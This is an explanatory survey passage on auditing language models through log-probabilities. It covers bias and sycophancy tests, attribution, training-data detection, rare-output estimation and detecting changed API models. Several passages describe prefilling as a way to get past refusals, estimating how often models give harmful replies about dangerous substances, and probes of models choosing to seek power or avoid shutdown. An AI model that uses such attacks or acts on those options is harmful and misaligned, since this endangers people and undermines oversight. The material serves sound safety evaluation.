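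### Tests for hidden bias and irrelevant cues

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, used the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits as their main measure. They wrote 65 scenarios in which "yes" favours the applicant, made eight versions of each by varying race and gender, and compared these 520 prompts with versions that mentioned neither. The absolute difference in log-odds averaged 1.34 for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.85 for GPT-4.1. A difference of 3.85 multiplies or divides the odds by 47.

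Both models also favoured some groups over others to a statistically significant degree. The two averages include any reaction to the new wording as well as this favouritism, because the neutral versions use "they" instead of "he" or "she" and the averages have no paraphrase control. GPT-4.1's limit of twenty tokens also means that very one-sided answers may give only a bound.

Telling the models to ignore race and gender moved their answers further from the neutral versions, with average differences of 2.49 for Qwen and 4.64 for GPT-4.1. Asking what they would have decided without that information raised the differences to 5.46 and 9.24.

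Log-odds can also measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user regardless of the merits. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) uses the log-probability of the answer that matches the user's opinion minus that of the answer that contradicts it. One of its models, Gemma 2 27B, had a 93% bias towards option A, so the study presented each of its 300 questions twice, with the options swapped, to largely cancel out this bias.

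The order of options in a prompt can change a prediction as much as the feature under study. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models. The advantage of being listed first was as large as any demographic effect they measured.

The result also depends on the neutral prompt. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about personal decisions such as naming a cat. The study sampled replies instead of using log-probabilities. Rephrasing "Is Luna the better choice?" as "Luna is the better choice, right?" lowered agreement by 7.1 percentage points on average. When the neutral question was "Should I go with Luna?", the equivalent change lowered it by 17.0 points.

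Part of that gap may come from measuring in percentage points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, agreement fell from 24% to 4% with the first wording and from 59% to 8% with the second. The second drop is about 2.5 times as large as the first in percentage points, but only about 1.4 times as large in log-odds (2.8 versus 2.0). The log-odds figures are approximate because each percentage is an average over 20 decisions.

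Counting replies works for models that return no log-probabilities, but a rare answer may never appear in the sample, just as it may be missing from a top-5 list. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) counted how often six models gave an answer when the user hinted for it and when the user hinted against it. The score is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two rates, with 0.000001 added to each to avoid dividing by zero. Mistral Large 3 scored 5.97 in one condition. With 500 prompts, the score can't exceed about 2.7 if both counts are above zero, so the model must never have given the answer when the user hinted against it, and the added constant largely determined the score. A count of zero in 500 puts the true rate below about 0.6% with 95% confidence, which supports a score of at least about 2.2.

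Some tests measure only the right answer's log-probability. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) rewrites physics problems in ways that shouldn't affect the answer and records the largest drop in each group of versions. For Qwen2.5-7B, adding an irrelevant variable caused a drop of at least 0.5 nats in 12 of 35 groups. Switching to equivalent units caused a drop that large in all five groups scored. A drop of 0.5 nats reduces the answer's probability to about 61% of its former value, so the model may still get the problem right.

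### Attributing an answer to parts of a prompt

If the user doesn't know which part of a prompt matters, the same measurement can search for it. The simplest method removes one part at a time:

A_i = log P(answer | full prompt) − log P(answer | prompt without part i)

A score of 0.69 means removing the part halves the answer's probability. A negative score means the part made the answer less likely. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies this kind of log ratio to individual tokens in the prompt.

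Removing one part at a time can miss information that appears twice. If two sentences state the applicant's income, removing only one may change nothing, so both would score near zero. *ContextCite* (2024) removes random groups of sentences, so some versions of the prompt lack both. It then fits a linear model that predicts the probability of the original response from which sentences are present, and uses each sentence's weight as its score. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, which reduces the number of versions needed. In one example, 32 versions were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

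If a prompt has only a few parts, every combination can be tested. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) studied anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. In one prompt, a roulette wheel lands on 10 or 65, and the question that follows is what percentage of the United Nations' members are African countries. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% in six small open models, and the average estimate was usually higher with the higher number.

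Valencia-Clavijo measured the number's contribution by dividing each prompt into four fields and testing all 16 combinations. The number's score, its Banzhaf value, is the average change in an answer's log-probability when the number is added to each of the eight combinations of the other fields. The scores didn't always match the shifts in the estimates. One possible reason is that removing a field can leave a broken sentence, such as "The roulette wheel landed on ." The score then includes the effect of the broken sentence.

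These methods are also harder to apply to longer answers because they measure the probability of one exact response, and a model may express the same idea in different words after an edit. According to *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), the original response's probability then drops sharply even though the meaning hasn't changed. Scoring a long response also requires log-probabilities for text the user supplies, which many APIs don't return. Restricting the answer to a single token avoids both problems, and a top-5 list is enough as long as that token stays in it.

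### Outputs and internal mechanisms

These experiments can show that an input affects the output, but not which computation inside the model produces the effect. In the loan example, the model might have used the phrase to estimate the applicant's future income, or it might have reacted to the word "changed" because of an association learned in training. Further edits could test whether that word matters in other sentences, but they wouldn't show which part of the network processes it.

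Activation patching can test this, but it requires access to the model's internals. Researchers run the model on both prompts and save its activations, the intermediate values it computes. They then rerun one prompt, replacing one component's activations with those from the other run. Suppose they run the prompt with the job-change phrase, insert one component's activations from the run without it, and the log-odds rise from 0.22 to 1.10. The patch restored 0.88 of the 1.45 lost by adding the phrase, or about 61%, so part of the phrase's effect probably passes through that component.

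Activation patching, which changes a model's internal activations, often uses the same outcome measure as a test from outside the model. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) mainly measures how far a patch reduces the logit difference between two names, rather than counting changed answers. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) notes that a logit difference does not detect components that raise or lower both answers' logits equally. The choice of measure can affect which component looks important. In an experiment on GPT-2 XL's recall of facts, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the last token of the subject's name seemed more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

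*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) examines why irrelevant text makes models perform worse. It tests eight attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that copy earlier text. When the prompt contained both useful and irrelevant text, preventing these heads from reading that text changed the correct answer's logit by only 0.026 to 0.145 across five models. This test requires access to the model's internals, because editing the prompt can't switch off specific heads while leaving the text in place.

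Researchers can also find information in a model's intermediate layers that doesn't affect its output. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or White. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with White names, and the logit difference between approving and denying didn't vary significantly between the groups either. But the average difference between the two groups' hidden states grew through the layers and almost disappeared in the last one.

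Tripathy and Buckmann then added this average difference, multiplied by up to 40, to the model's middle layers. This reversed nearly all of the 32 approvals they tested for applicants with White-associated names. The result shows that amplifying this information can affect decisions, but not that the information does so in normal use. The original difference was about 1% of the size of the hidden states, so multiplying it by 40 is a large disturbance.

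Finding no bias in the output is also weak evidence about prompts the user hasn't tried. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) added realistic details to hiring prompts, such as company names and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Racial and gender gaps of up to 12% in interview rates appeared, even with anti-bias instructions that had worked in simpler tests.

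## Scoring text the model did not choose to write

The uses so far rely on probabilities at positions the model reached while generating its own answer, usually the first token. Some audits start from a particular text instead. A publisher may want to know whether a model memorised one of its articles, and a safety team may want the probability that a model gives a specific dangerous reply.

Users can seldom answer such questions from the lists that come with a generated reply, because each list depends on the tokens the model has already written. To score " rainy and cold" in the weather example, the user needs the probability of " and" after " rainy", but the model would write " rainy" only about once in 67 attempts. The user therefore has to supply the text's earlier tokens at each step, whatever the model would have written.

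### Two ways to force a text

One way to score text the model did not write is to put it in the prompt and request log-probabilities for the prompt tokens as well as the generated ones. A model computes a next-token distribution at every position of its input in a single pass, so a server given "The weather tomorrow will be rainy and cold" can return the log-probabilities of " rainy", " and" and " cold" together.

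The other way is prefilling, in which the user writes the beginning of the reply and the model continues from there. The user can score a text by prefilling one more token of it with each request and finding the next token in the returned list. A 500-token article takes 500 requests, and scoring all of it requires every list to include the article's next token.

The two methods can give different results on a chat model, because markers in the input separate the user's messages from the model's replies. If a dangerous sentence is in the user's message, its score reflects how likely a user is to write it. An audit of the model's behaviour has to place the sentence in the model's turn.

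### What the services still allow

OpenAI's older completions interface had an `echo` option that returned the prompt along with the completion, as LiteLLM's *text completion* explains. With log-probabilities switched on, it also scored the user's text. The limit of five alternatives did little harm here because, according to OpenAI's reference for that interface, the response includes the chosen token's log-probability even when it is outside the top five, so a position can have six entries.

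Users report that OpenAI removed this combination from GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct in October 2023 and kept it only for its base models. The chat interface most developers now use returns log-probabilities only for the reply.

Anthropic never returned log-probabilities, but it allowed prefilling, so an outsider could write the opening of Claude's reply and count how often each continuation followed. The article that O'Reilly reprinted notes that prefilling ended with the Claude 4.6 models. Laravel News' *Claude Opus 4.6 adds adaptive thinking, 128K output, compaction API, and more* lists the removal as a breaking change, since the API now returns an error for such requests. Going through another company's cloud doesn't avoid this, as a user of Google's Vertex AI reported the same error from Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in the forum thread *Bug*.

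Prefilling also helps attackers, because a model may be less likely to refuse once its reply begins with agreement. The O'Reilly article mentions a study in which such attacks worked very well on open-weight models. It argues that providers could keep prefilling and use classifiers to screen for these attacks, as many already do for other malicious prompts.

Open-weight models have neither restriction when people run them on their own machines. vLLM has a `prompt_logprobs` setting, and the person running the model can edit its side of a conversation as freely as the user's. A company that hosts the same model may not offer these options, so its customers have to test for them.

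### Was this text in the training data?

Membership inference is the attempt to find out whether a model's training data included a particular text. The simplest test uses the average loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the text's tokens:

L = −(1/n) Σ_i log p(w_i | w_1, …, w_{i−1})

Training lowers a model's loss on the texts in its training data, so a low loss on a text is some evidence that the text was in that data. The evidence is weak because a model also predicts text outside its training data well if the text is simple or formulaic.

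*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced an alternative called Min-K% Prob. It assumes that an unseen text usually contains a few words the model finds very unlikely, while a text from the training data has fewer of them. The score is the mean log-probability of the least likely k% of tokens:

Min-K%(w) = (1/|S|) Σ_{i ∈ S} log p(w_i | w_1, …, w_{i−1})

S is the set of those tokens and |S| is their number. Here are two invented texts of ten tokens each, with k = 20:

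| | Two lowest log-probabilities | Sum of the other eight | Average | Min-20% score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | −5.0, −3.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| Text B | −1.4, −1.3 | −7.3 | −1.0 | −1.35 |

The average-loss test doesn't distinguish these two texts. Text B has the higher Min-20% score, so it is the more likely of the two to come from the training data. This rule is easy to reverse by mistake. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) used the method to check that its test questions were new to the models, but its appendix has the rule backwards, with a high score meaning that a text was not in the training data.

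The 2023 paper tested the method on LLaMA, GPT-Neo and Pythia models with WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia text. It compared Min-K% with the average loss and with several corrections for easy text, such as dividing by a measure of how well a file compressor shrinks the text or a smaller model predicts it. Later work treated Min-K% as a standard method, but according to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), it tends to classify unseen text made of common words as training text.

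A more serious criticism is that a method can succeed on the WikiMIA benchmark by detecting a text's age rather than whether the model was trained on it. *Gap-K%* (2026) describes how WikiMIA labels pages about events by date, counting older pages as training data and newer ones as unseen. The newer pages mention people and events that could not have been in the training data, so the model would assign them lower probabilities than the older pages even if it had seen neither. A program that only looked for recent years in the text might also score well.

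A fairer test compares texts of the same kind and period, which is possible when the training data is public. *Gap-K%* also uses such a benchmark, MIMIR, built for models trained on the Pile, a public text collection.

Recent results are modest, even on benchmarks like WikiMIA that include several text lengths and paraphrases. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) tested five open models with 2.7 to 20 billion parameters. On the shortest texts, Min-K% averaged 62.3 and perplexity averaged 62.2. Perplexity ranks texts exactly as the average loss does. These figures are presumably AUROCs in per cent, where guessing would score 50. Across the four text lengths, Min-K%'s average ranged from 56.4 to 62.3 on original texts and from 52.7 to 58.1 on paraphrases. The newer Min-K%++, which rescales each token's log-probability using the whole distribution,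 did worse than Min-K% on the shortest texts and better on the longest.

An AUROC of 62% is too low to support an accusation about a single text. If the scores of seen and unseen texts followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the unseen texts would correctly flag only about 11% of the seen ones.

The same weak signal is more useful for a whole collection than for a single text. Under the same assumption, the average scores of a hundred seen and a hundred comparable unseen texts would differ by about three standard errors. Finding comparable texts is the hard part, because a difference in date or subject could produce the same gap. A publisher might use unreleased drafts from the same months as the texts it published.

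Verbatim memorisation leaves a much stronger signal. Suppose a user gives a model the first half of a paragraph, and the model assigns each of the paragraph's next 50 tokens a probability of 0.95. The chance that it writes all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If it had never seen the paragraph and the log-probabilities averaged −2, the chance would be e^−100. A long exact continuation is therefore good evidence of memorisation, unless the passage is a formula or a widely copied quotation. But a model can learn from a text without memorising it, so the text may have been in the training data even if the model can't continue it.

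### Training-text tests with five tokens

If the API returns prompt log-probabilities, the length of the list of top tokens doesn't matter for the average loss or Min-K%, because they need only the log-probability of each actual token. The same is true when the model writes the memorised passage itself. Min-K%++ can't be computed in either case because it needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

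If the user has to work through the text with one top-five list per position, they can score it exactly when every token has a probability above 1/6, because such a token is always among the top five. The least likely token in Text B has a log-probability of −1.4, or a probability of about 0.25, so five tokens per position are enough to score B exactly.

In Text A, the two least likely tokens have probabilities of about 0.007 and 0.05, and both could be missing from the top-5 list. Suppose the fifth listed tokens at those positions have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.06. The missing log-probabilities are then at most −3.91 and −2.81, so the Min-20% score is at most −3.36 (the true score is −4.0). This bound is still low enough to rank A below B. Two texts that both contain surprising words would be harder to compare, because the tokens that Min-K% averages are the ones most likely to be missing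 from a short list.

### Outputs too rare to sample

The other main use of forced scoring is to measure how likely a model is to write something it almost never writes. If an output has a probability of one in a million, the number of samples n needed to see it at least once with 95% confidence satisfies

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n = 0.95

which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999999, or about three million. Estimating the probability to within about 10% would take a hundred occurrences, or 100 million samples. Forced scoring gives the figure in one pass, however small it is.

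But that pass scores only one exact wording. Even if one dangerous sentence has a tiny probability, the model may still be unsafe, because most of the probability of a harmful reply may lie on wordings nobody thought to score.

A single test can miss harmful replies that are common enough to matter. Angell, Singhal and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five open models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies per request, the model gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests.

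Their method for estimating these probabilities more cheaply is importance sampling. They alter the model's activations to make a less safe version, draw replies x from that version, and correct for the change:

P(harmful) ≈ (1/k) Σ_i h(x_i) × p(x_i) / q(x_i)

Here k is the number of replies, h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, p is the original model's probability for the whole reply, and q is the altered version's. Suppose harmful replies make up 10% of the altered version's output and each is a thousand times less likely under the original. About 50 of 500 replies would be harmful, and each would count as 0.001, so the estimate would be 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling from the original model would produce one harmful reply in every 10,000 on average. Angell and colleagues report that their method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10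 to 20 times fewer samples.

The formula needs p(x) for text that another model wrote. Prompt log-probabilities provide this, but a list of generated tokens does not. The formula can also fail without warning. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that the altered model may rarely produce some kinds of failure that the original does produce. Most estimates will then be too low, and when such a reply does appear, its very large weight can dominate the result.

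### Forecasting risk from a small set of prompts

Even an exact probability for each test prompt leaves out the prompts that only real users will send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how dangerous the worst of those will be. They call the probability that a prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, p, and convert it to a score:

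ψ = −log(−log p)

For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a nearly straight line as that score rises through the high end. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

Suppose, as an invented example, that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6 and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. Making the prompts ten times rarer divides the exponent by 1.5, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, the same factor applies at every tenfold step. One prompt in 10,000 would then reach 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 would reach 10^−1.78, or 1.7%, although no prompt in the test came close to that.

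For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues used a model to write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The behaviour was usually one fixed sentence containing harmful instructions, which a model can score in a single pass. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 86% were when 900 requests were used to predict 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

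A sentence with a low probability can also become likely over many requests. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of producing the sentence, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Jones and colleagues used 1,000 requests to forecast this total risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

The fixed sentence is a poor stand-in for harmful instructions in general, so the researchers also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku that counted any reply containing a relevant keyword. This required at least 100 sampled replies to each of 10,000 requests. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by only 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, but the test used substances for which harmful replies were common enough to appear in samples.

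The extrapolation depends on the test set containing the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a prompt type that occurs once in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while ten billion prompts from users would contain about a hundred. Scores on ordinary prompts may give no information about these rare ones.

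Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring the probability that a reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen for its large error, the forecast for Qwen3-0.6B was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. Jones and colleagues had found the opposite tendency, with only 34% of their forecasts of the highest probability too low. Jones and colleagues' requests all came from one automated process, so their test set was more likely to resemble later requests. Real users' requests vary more, so Schwarzer and Niekum's result is the better guide to deployment.

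The line may also bend. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) studies a related way of fitting the extremes of test scores and recommends checking whether the result holds with a different cut-off for "extreme". Someone using the ten highest scores could repeat the forecast with the top twenty or fifty. Someone who can train the model could instead use Schwarzer and Niekum's method, which retrains it so that its highest scores follow a line. This cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main tests.

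A top-5 limit rules out scoring a long fixed sentence from ordinary replies, but the method can still be used for multiple-choice answers. Jones and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under 100,000 system prompts. They used the probability of the misaligned option as the score, and their forecast of the highest score was off by 0.05 on average. When a question has only two options, both should usually appear in the top five. Even if the misaligned answer is missing for most prompts, the forecast uses only the ten highest scores, which are the most likely to be listed.

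### Estimating rare outputs over random inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study a different kind of rarity. They ask how often a random input, such as a string of English words drawn by frequency, makes a particular token the most likely next token. Their models always output the most likely token, so only the input is random.

They used three very small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was allowed roughly 65,000 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

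Two of the methods use importance sampling on inputs. Independent-token sampling uses gradients to find which input tokens raise the target's logit, then draws those tokens more often. Metropolis–Hastings sampling changes one token at a time in a random walk towards inputs that give the target a higher logit, so it can also find tokens that raise the logit only in combination.

The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary inputs. Gaussian logit difference fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. Quadratic logit decomposition splits the model's last hidden state into two parts and combines the first part from each sample with the second part from every sample, so 65,000 samples yield over four billion artificial ones. The second method is valid only if the two parts vary independently.

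The loss for an estimate q of a true probability p is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7 and one ten times too high costs 1.4. These are the averages over the eight kinds of input:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian logit difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
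| Independent-token sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but these losses overstate its accuracy. Many of its raw estimates were zero, which makes the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. Using a loss that stays finite at zero, they found that importance sampling often missed the rarest tokens completely, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate their probabilities.

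Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into easier steps. A one-in-a-million event, for example, can be split into six steps that each succeed one time in ten. The method searches for hidden states that come steadily closer to producing the target. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered, and some were far too low. Parulekar and Liu suggest that people auditing for catastrophic failures may prefer the method that overestimates, because missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

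These methods are hard to use through a commercial API. The two sampling methods need gradients, and the methods that work on hidden states need access to the model's internals. Only Gaussian logit difference could run on log-probabilities alone, since the gap it uses is the log-odds of the target against the top token, but it barely beat a constant guess. With a top-5 limit, the target would be missing for nearly every input, so we would have only an upper bound on the gap and could not fit the Gaussian.

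## Detecting a changed or substituted model

Developers choose an API model by name but can't see what is actually running. The provider may update the model, change its system prompt or move it to other hardware without notice. The provider may also save money by quantizing the model (storing its weights with fewer bits) or substituting a cheaper one.

Some changes are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's replies in 2025 and went unnoticed for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In the same year, altered system prompts reached users of Grok on X three times.

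An auditor needs only a record of an endpoint's earlier outputs to check whether it has changed, but this check would miss an endpoint that has served the wrong model from the start. To check whether an endpoint serves the model it advertises, the auditor needs a trusted source for comparison, such as the developer's own API or, for an open-weight model, a copy on the auditor's own machine.

### Logprob tracking

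Logprob tracking, the method that Chauvin and colleagues introduced in 2025, looks for changes in the log-probabilities of a single output token:

1. Send the one-letter prompt "x", ask for one output token with its top-k list, and repeat the call. The paper's tests use ten calls.
2. Do the same at a later date.
3. Make a table with a row for each call and a column for every token that appeared in any list. If a call's list lacks a token, fill the gap with the lowest log-probability in that list.
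4. Average each column separately for the two dates.
5. Take the absolute difference between each token's two averages, and average these differences over all tokens.

The result is the test statistic:

S = (1/n) Σ_i |ā_i(before) − ā_i(after)|

Here n is the number of tokens in the table, and ā_i is the average log-probability of token i. In this invented case, the API returns only two tokens per call, and the auditor makes four calls on each date. The brackets mark filled gaps:

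| Call | "Hello" | "Hi" | "It" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, 1 | −0.50 | −1.20 | (−1.20) |
| Before, 2 | −0.52 | −1.16 | (−1.16) |
| Before, 3 | −0.48 | −1.24 | (−1.24) |
| Before, 4 | −0.50 | −1.20 | (−1.20) |
| **Average before** | −0.50 | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| After, 1 | −0.60 | −1.50 | (−1.50) |
| After, 2 | −0.62 | (−1.46) | −1.46 |
| After, 3 | −0.58 | −1.54 | (−1.54) |
| After, 4 | −0.60 | (−1.50) | −1.50 |
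| **Average after** | −0.60 | −1.50 | −1.50 |

The differences are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.30, so S is 0.233. Identical requests vary slightly anyway, so the auditor uses a permutation test to check whether 0.233 is unusually large. If the model hadn't changed, it wouldn't matter which calls came from which date, and any other division of the eight calls into two groups of four should give a similar S. Of the 70 possible divisions, only the real one and the same one with the groups swapped give a value as high as 0.233, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. That is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the auditor concludes that the endpoint has changed.

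The short list hides most of the change in the log-probability of "It". Before the change, "Hello" and "Hi" left about 0.09 of the probability for all other tokens, so the true log-probability of "It" was at most −2.38. The true value then rose to about −1.50, but the filled-in values show a fall from −1.20 to −1.50. If a third entry had shown "It" at −2.50 before the change and both "Hi" and "It" at −1.50 after it, S would have been 0.467, twice as large.

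### Results on known changes

To measure how small a change the method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it on 1 to 512 examples, setting some of its weights to zero, or adding random noise to them. They applied it to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 290 altered versions.

They compared logprob tracking with two other methods. One checks whether the model's accuracy on each of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions has changed. The other, from Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* (2024), compares the text of whole replies. AUC (also called AUROC) is here the chance that the test statistic is higher when comparing the original model with an altered version than when comparing the original with itself.

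| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Tokens per test (in / out) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | 28 / 20 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | 210,000 / 9,900 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | 29,000 / 20,000 | $146 |

The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices. The token counts imply one call per prompt each hour, so collecting ten new calls for a test would take ten hours. Making ten new calls every hour would raise the cost of logprob tracking to about $1.40 a year, still far below the cost of the other methods. Logprob tracking's advantage in accuracy over the algebra questions is less certain, because the confidence intervals overlap widely.

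The averages also combine results for large and tiny changes to the model. Logprob tracking still had an AUC of about 0.9 when only one weight in 1,024 was set to zero. The algebra questions reached that level only when one weight in 16 was set to zero, and model equality testing only when half were. Logprob tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. In one small Qwen model, a LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

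### Monitoring live endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues also sent "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They compared each day's 24 calls with those of the day before. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 438 false alarms per endpoint each year, so they flagged a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

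They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability. OpenAI, Azure and xAI, which mostly serve closed models, accounted for about a quarter of the monitoring time but only three of the changes, none of which were on OpenAI's own endpoints.

No provider confirmed a change. Chauvin and colleagues asked four of them about the earlier cases. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The number of false alarms among the 37 is therefore unknown. The strict rule makes random fluctuation an unlikely cause, but it also made the live monitoring much less sensitive than the benchmark. The live monitoring would have missed the change in the toy case, where S was 0.233.

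The paper doesn't test how the length of the list affects detection. Fireworks and Azure returned only five tokens, and the method still found nine suspected changes at Fireworks and two at Azure. Five tokens are evidently enough to notice some large changes, and may be enough for many small ones, since most changes to a model alter all its weights, which shifts the top five log-probabilities along with the rest. Anyone with stored 20-token lists could check this by cutting them to five tokens and repeating the tests.

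The method can miss a change that doesn't affect the first token, such as a setting that makes replies shorter. It also can't tell whether a change came from a new model or a new graphics card. It works only with APIs that return log-probabilities, which rules out OpenAI's newest models.

### The rank-based uniformity test

A user who suspects that a provider is serving a quantized copy of an open-weight model can check by running a genuine copy locally. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only text from the API. The log-probabilities come from the local copy, run with the same sampling settings. A top-5 limit on the API therefore doesn't affect the test, but the test can't check a closed model such as GPT-4.1, which the user can't run locally.

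The auditor sends a prompt to the API once and to the local copy 100 times, then uses the local copy to score all 101 replies. Each token in a reply has a rank in the local copy's next-token distribution, and the reply's score is the average logarithm of these ranks. A reply made of predictable tokens gets a low score.

Next, the auditor finds where the API's reply falls among the local ones:

r = (number of local replies with a lower score + U × number tied) / 100

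U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 60 local replies score lower, 4 are tied and U is 0.5, then r is 0.62. If the API serves the same model, its reply is equally likely to rank anywhere among the local ones, so over many prompts r should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a third of the values were above 0.9, the API's replies would be too surprising to have come from the claimed model. Zhu and colleagues use 100 prompts and a standard test of evenness, the Cramér–von Mises test.

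They also considered providers that send only some requests to a substitute model. The table gives the average power (the probability that a test detects a real difference) as the substitute's share of the replies rises from 0 to 100%. A test that couldn't detect the substitute at all would have a power of about 0.05, its false-alarm rate.

| Substitute | Rank-based test | Model equality testing |
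|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Hidden jailbreak prompt, six cases | 0.858–0.895 | 0.753–0.816 |

Both tests readily detected a hidden system prompt that encourages harmful replies, but they mostly failed to detect 8-bit quantization. An 8-bit copy behaves so much like the original that this failure may matter little to users, except those who paid for full precision.

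### Inferring numerical precision

Log-probabilities can also reveal the number format a provider uses for its logits. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, ICLR 2026) shows how to do this from one API call. Common formats include FP32, which uses 32 bits per number, and BF16, which uses 16 and can represent only 65,536 values. Near 1, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.008 apart.

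An API returns log-probabilities in a fine-grained format, so they don't look rounded. But adding back the constant that separates log-probabilities from logits recovers the rounded values. Zhang's blog version of the paper, *precision extraction*, gives this example, in which the constant is 3.137399:

| Token | Log-probability | Recovered logit |
|---|---|---|
| Line break | −1.012399 | 2.125 |
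| " I" | −2.371774 | 0.765625 |
| " " | −2.828806 | 0.30859375 |
| " You" | −3.793649 | −0.65625 |
| " It" | −4.059275 | −0.921875 |

All five recovered logits are exact BF16 values. To find the constant that separates the logits from the log-probabilities, the method assumes that the first logit is one of the 65,536 possible BF16 values, each of which gives a candidate constant. It adds each candidate to the other log-probabilities and keeps it only if every sum is within 0.00001 of a BF16 value. If no candidate remains for BF16 or the other low-precision formats, the method reports FP32.

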